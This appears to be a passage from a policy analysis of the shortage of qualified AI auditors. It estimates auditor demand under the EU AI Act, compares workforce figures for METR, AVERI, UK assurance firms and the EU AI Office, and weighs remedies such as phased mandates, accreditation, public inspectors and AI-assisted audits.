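The broadest estimate is for Britain. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the British AI assurance market at 524 firms with about 12,600 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The estimate covers goods as well as services, so it includes companies that sell compliance software but are not auditors.

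Counts of frontier evaluators are far smaller and have a similar problem. METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything, though it has since reviewed developers' risk reports. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI was not exactly trying to be the auditor.

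| Group | Size | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| British AI assurance firms, 2024 | About 12,600 people | Sellers of software and advice as well as auditors |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Researchers as well as people who test companies' models |
| EU AI Office's evaluation unit, July 2026 | 36 people | Officials, who supervise companies and don't sell audits |
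| METR, August 2026 | 35 people | The whole team, including people who don't review companies |
| AVERI, January 2026 | 14 planned staff | People who design and promote audits |
| Bodies accredited for biometric AI under the AI Act, March 2026 | 1 company | Accreditation only, which is not designation |

Adding these figures up would be meaningless. A British consultant who helps banks document their credit models can't do a METR researcher's job, and METR's researchers have no legal power to certify a face recognition system.

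### How many auditors Europe might need

Nobody will know how many high-risk systems are on the European market until providers start registering them in December 2027. For illustration, suppose there are 5,000 and each needs 60 working days of auditing a year, or 300,000 days in total. If an auditor works 200 days a year, Europe would need 1,500 full-time auditors.

All three numbers are guesses, and changing them makes a big difference:

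| Change to the assumptions | Days of work a year | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 days per system | 100,000 | 500 |
| 20,000 systems | 1,200,000 | 6,000 |
| Three updates a year, each needing 15 more days | 525,000 | 2,625 |
| Auditors can spend only 150 days a year on audits | 300,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the 500 riskiest systems | 30,000 | 150 |

At €1,000 a day, a 60-day audit would cost €60,000, more than a third of the €170,000 at which the Commission valued an average high-risk system in 2021. The Commission's upper estimate for verification, €7,500, would pay for seven and a half days. If each audit took that long, about 190 auditors could cover all 5,000 systems. They would have time to read the hiring tool's test log and notice the missing comparison by age, but not to collect nurses' applications and run them through the tool.

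Even 1,500 auditors would be only about 12% of the people in Britain's assurance market. If one in eight of those people could learn to audit hiring or credit software, Britain alone would have enough auditors. So the claim that hardly anyone can audit AI looks too pessimistic for ordinary software, provided people can learn the missing skills on the job.

If 15 of the 60 days in each audit need a person who can test machine-learning models properly, auditing 5,000 systems a year takes 75,000 days of testing, or 375 testers working 200 days each. If Europe has only 100 such testers, they can cover about 1,300 systems a year, however many lawyers and accountants join the teams.

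Frontier developers need far fewer auditors, but few are available. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin (2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*) that "the AI universe is a very small one". Six companies signed the White House accord. If each wanted six evaluators on its premises, as METR provides at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, one more than METR employed in August. State laws could raise demand further. Irwin reports that a bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require yearly compliance audits and, about every four months, independent evaluations of catastrophic risk.

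### Why there are so few

METR's experience suggests that pay only partly explains the shortage of auditors. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, and 金融界 reports offers of up to $503,000 a year. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in the interview that it could raise the money to grow but was held back by a lack of qualified people. AVERI expects similar costs. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports a goal of $13m for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads.

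A nonprofit also can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary. But if only a few hundred people can do the work, higher pay mostly moves them between employers. Pay should matter less for auditing hiring software, since those auditors don't need to come from the same few hundred.

The lack of standards makes it harder to train auditors. Trainee accountants can study a set of rules and take an exam on them, but Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The lack of standards also hurts good auditors commercially. Bogen argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but ignores real risks. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

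People also learn auditing by doing it, and few get the chance to do it at a frontier developer. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that above all they need to talk to people. Outsiders who test models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Those with access need computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that its rising cost is putting pressure on evaluators as models become harder to measure.

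Liability may keep auditors away from the systems that most need auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors are usually much poorer than developers, so a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned from the audit. Suppose an audit firm owns $5m and expects to make $200,000 from reviewing a dangerous model. It should refuse if it sees more than a 4% chance that the job will bankrupt it. Victims could sue, and so could the developer if an honest report makes its share price fall.

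Full immunity would solve this, but it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful. The proposal would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would ensure that victims can still sue somebody. That seems better, though courts can apply the rule only once people agree on what good practice is.

The last cause is a lack of paying clients. DEKRA was accredited five months before the biometric duties were due to start, and then the EU postponed them by 16 months. Once harmonised standards exist, many of DEKRA's potential clients will be able to assess themselves instead. Both facts could discourage a company from training more AI assessors.

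### Whether self-assessment prolongs the shortage

Critics can argue that the Commission's model causes the auditor shortage used to justify it, because few people will train for audits that no law requires.

If Europe started with 200 competent auditors and their number grew by 50% a year, it would have more than 1,500 after five years. At 10% a year, reaching 1,500 would take about 22 years. The real growth rates are unknown, but a legal duty with a firm date is one of the few things that could plausibly raise them that much.

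The EU's audits of online platforms suggest that demand can bring in capable organisations quickly, at least for questions that resemble their existing work. Large accounting firms found the staff to do most of these audits in the first year.

The counterargument is that early mandates fill the gap with poor auditors. Gujarat had compulsory audits and certified audit firms, but many of the reports were false. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that demand grow over time but warns that "asking the impossible" encourages corner-cutting. Quality can matter more than coverage. Suppose 500 good auditors can examine a third of all systems and find 80% of the faults there. If faults are spread evenly, they find about 27% of the total. Fifteen hundred poor auditors who examine every system but find only 20% of the faults do worse, at three times the cost, and their reports would give people false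 confidence in the systems whose faults they missed.

Each argument is right about a different market. For hiring and credit software, many people have some of the expertise but no reason to acquire the rest, so self-assessment probably prolongs the shortage. Frontier developers already want more evaluators than exist, and METR can't hire enough people even though it has the money. A sudden audit mandate for frontier developers would mostly spread the same experts more thinly or bring in firms that know only the paperwork. A mandate that starts small and grows on a fixed timetable would reduce this problem in both markets.

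### Training people and checking their work

Universities are probably the quickest source of new auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes extra training for professors, postdocs and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. They would still have to learn how to gather evidence and when to disbelieve a company. They may also hope to work for the companies they audit, so they would need rules on changing jobs. Irwin reports that even supporters of outside audits worry that training will take longer than many people realise.

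In the meantime, teams from several organisations can help, with an accounting firm examining the controls and specialists testing the model. A similar arrangement has begun for AI agents. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI, have combined an established examination of security controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. But when the work is split, each firm can assume that another one checked the difficult part.

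Accreditation could show clients who is competent at what. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work on a team, so newcomers could gain experience. This scheme fits Chiodo's point about roles better than a single licence would. A register like California's helps people find auditors and remove bad ones, but it doesn't train any, and strict entry rules may reduce their number at first.

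Credentials are also a poor guide to how people behave once a client is paying them, as Gujarat showed. The proposal therefore calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could have a different auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of firms whose work doesn't hold up. It would also need to pay more than government salaries, so it would compete for the same scarce people.

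### Public money and public inspectors

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance providers, as steps towards professional certification, and promises £11m for new ways of assessing AI. The code and the framework deal with real causes of the shortage, but at AVERI's costs the money would pay for only about 30 people for one year. The plan can improve methods but won't by itself create a workforce.

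Governments could also hire inspectors directly. Inspectors don't need paying clients, so they can start before a private market exists and later supply it with experienced people. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, two members of Congress, told Irwin that they were working on a bill with a transition period, in which Jacobs said the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough independent organisations. The drawback is low pay, especially in American states, which have smaller budgets than the federal government. Inspectors are a more realistic answer for software used in hiring, where a government salary can compete, than for frontier models.

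### Letting AI do part of the audit

AI could reduce the human work in an audit, though interviews would take as long as before. Certifiers of medical devices have already begun to use AI, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. Suppose half of a 60-day audit is spent reading documents, and AI halves that time. The audit would then take 45 days, and Europe would need 1,125 auditors instead of 1,500.

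*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having AI analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive for a company to hand over. This could give auditors wider access as well as save time, if they can check how the tool works.

The main objection to using AI in audits is that it makes mistakes. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) argues that recent failures to control false AI output at large firms show how serious the problem is for auditing. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. That was a consulting report, and the models have improved since, but people rely on auditors to do the checking. The risk is lower if the AI only points to passages in the evidence and a person reads them. An auditor who uses a developer's own model to examine that developer also has a conflict of interest.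 Using a competitor's model would help, though the developer may not want its secrets to pass through it.

### Starting with the riskiest systems

None of these remedies will produce 1,500 good auditors by December 2027, but the EU could begin with fewer. Auditing the 500 riskiest systems would take about 150 people, and auditing a random 5% of the other 4,500 would take fewer than 70 more. The random audits would show whether the riskiest systems had been chosen correctly, and every other provider would know it could be audited.

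This would also give certifiers a market they could plan for, if the law said in advance when the next group of systems would follow. The dates should depend partly on whether there are enough competent auditors, so someone would have to measure this. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public reports, at least quarterly, on the amount and growth of audit capacity and on whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The Commission could use these figures when it considers extending outside checks under Article 43(6), since it must take certifiers' capacity into account anyway.
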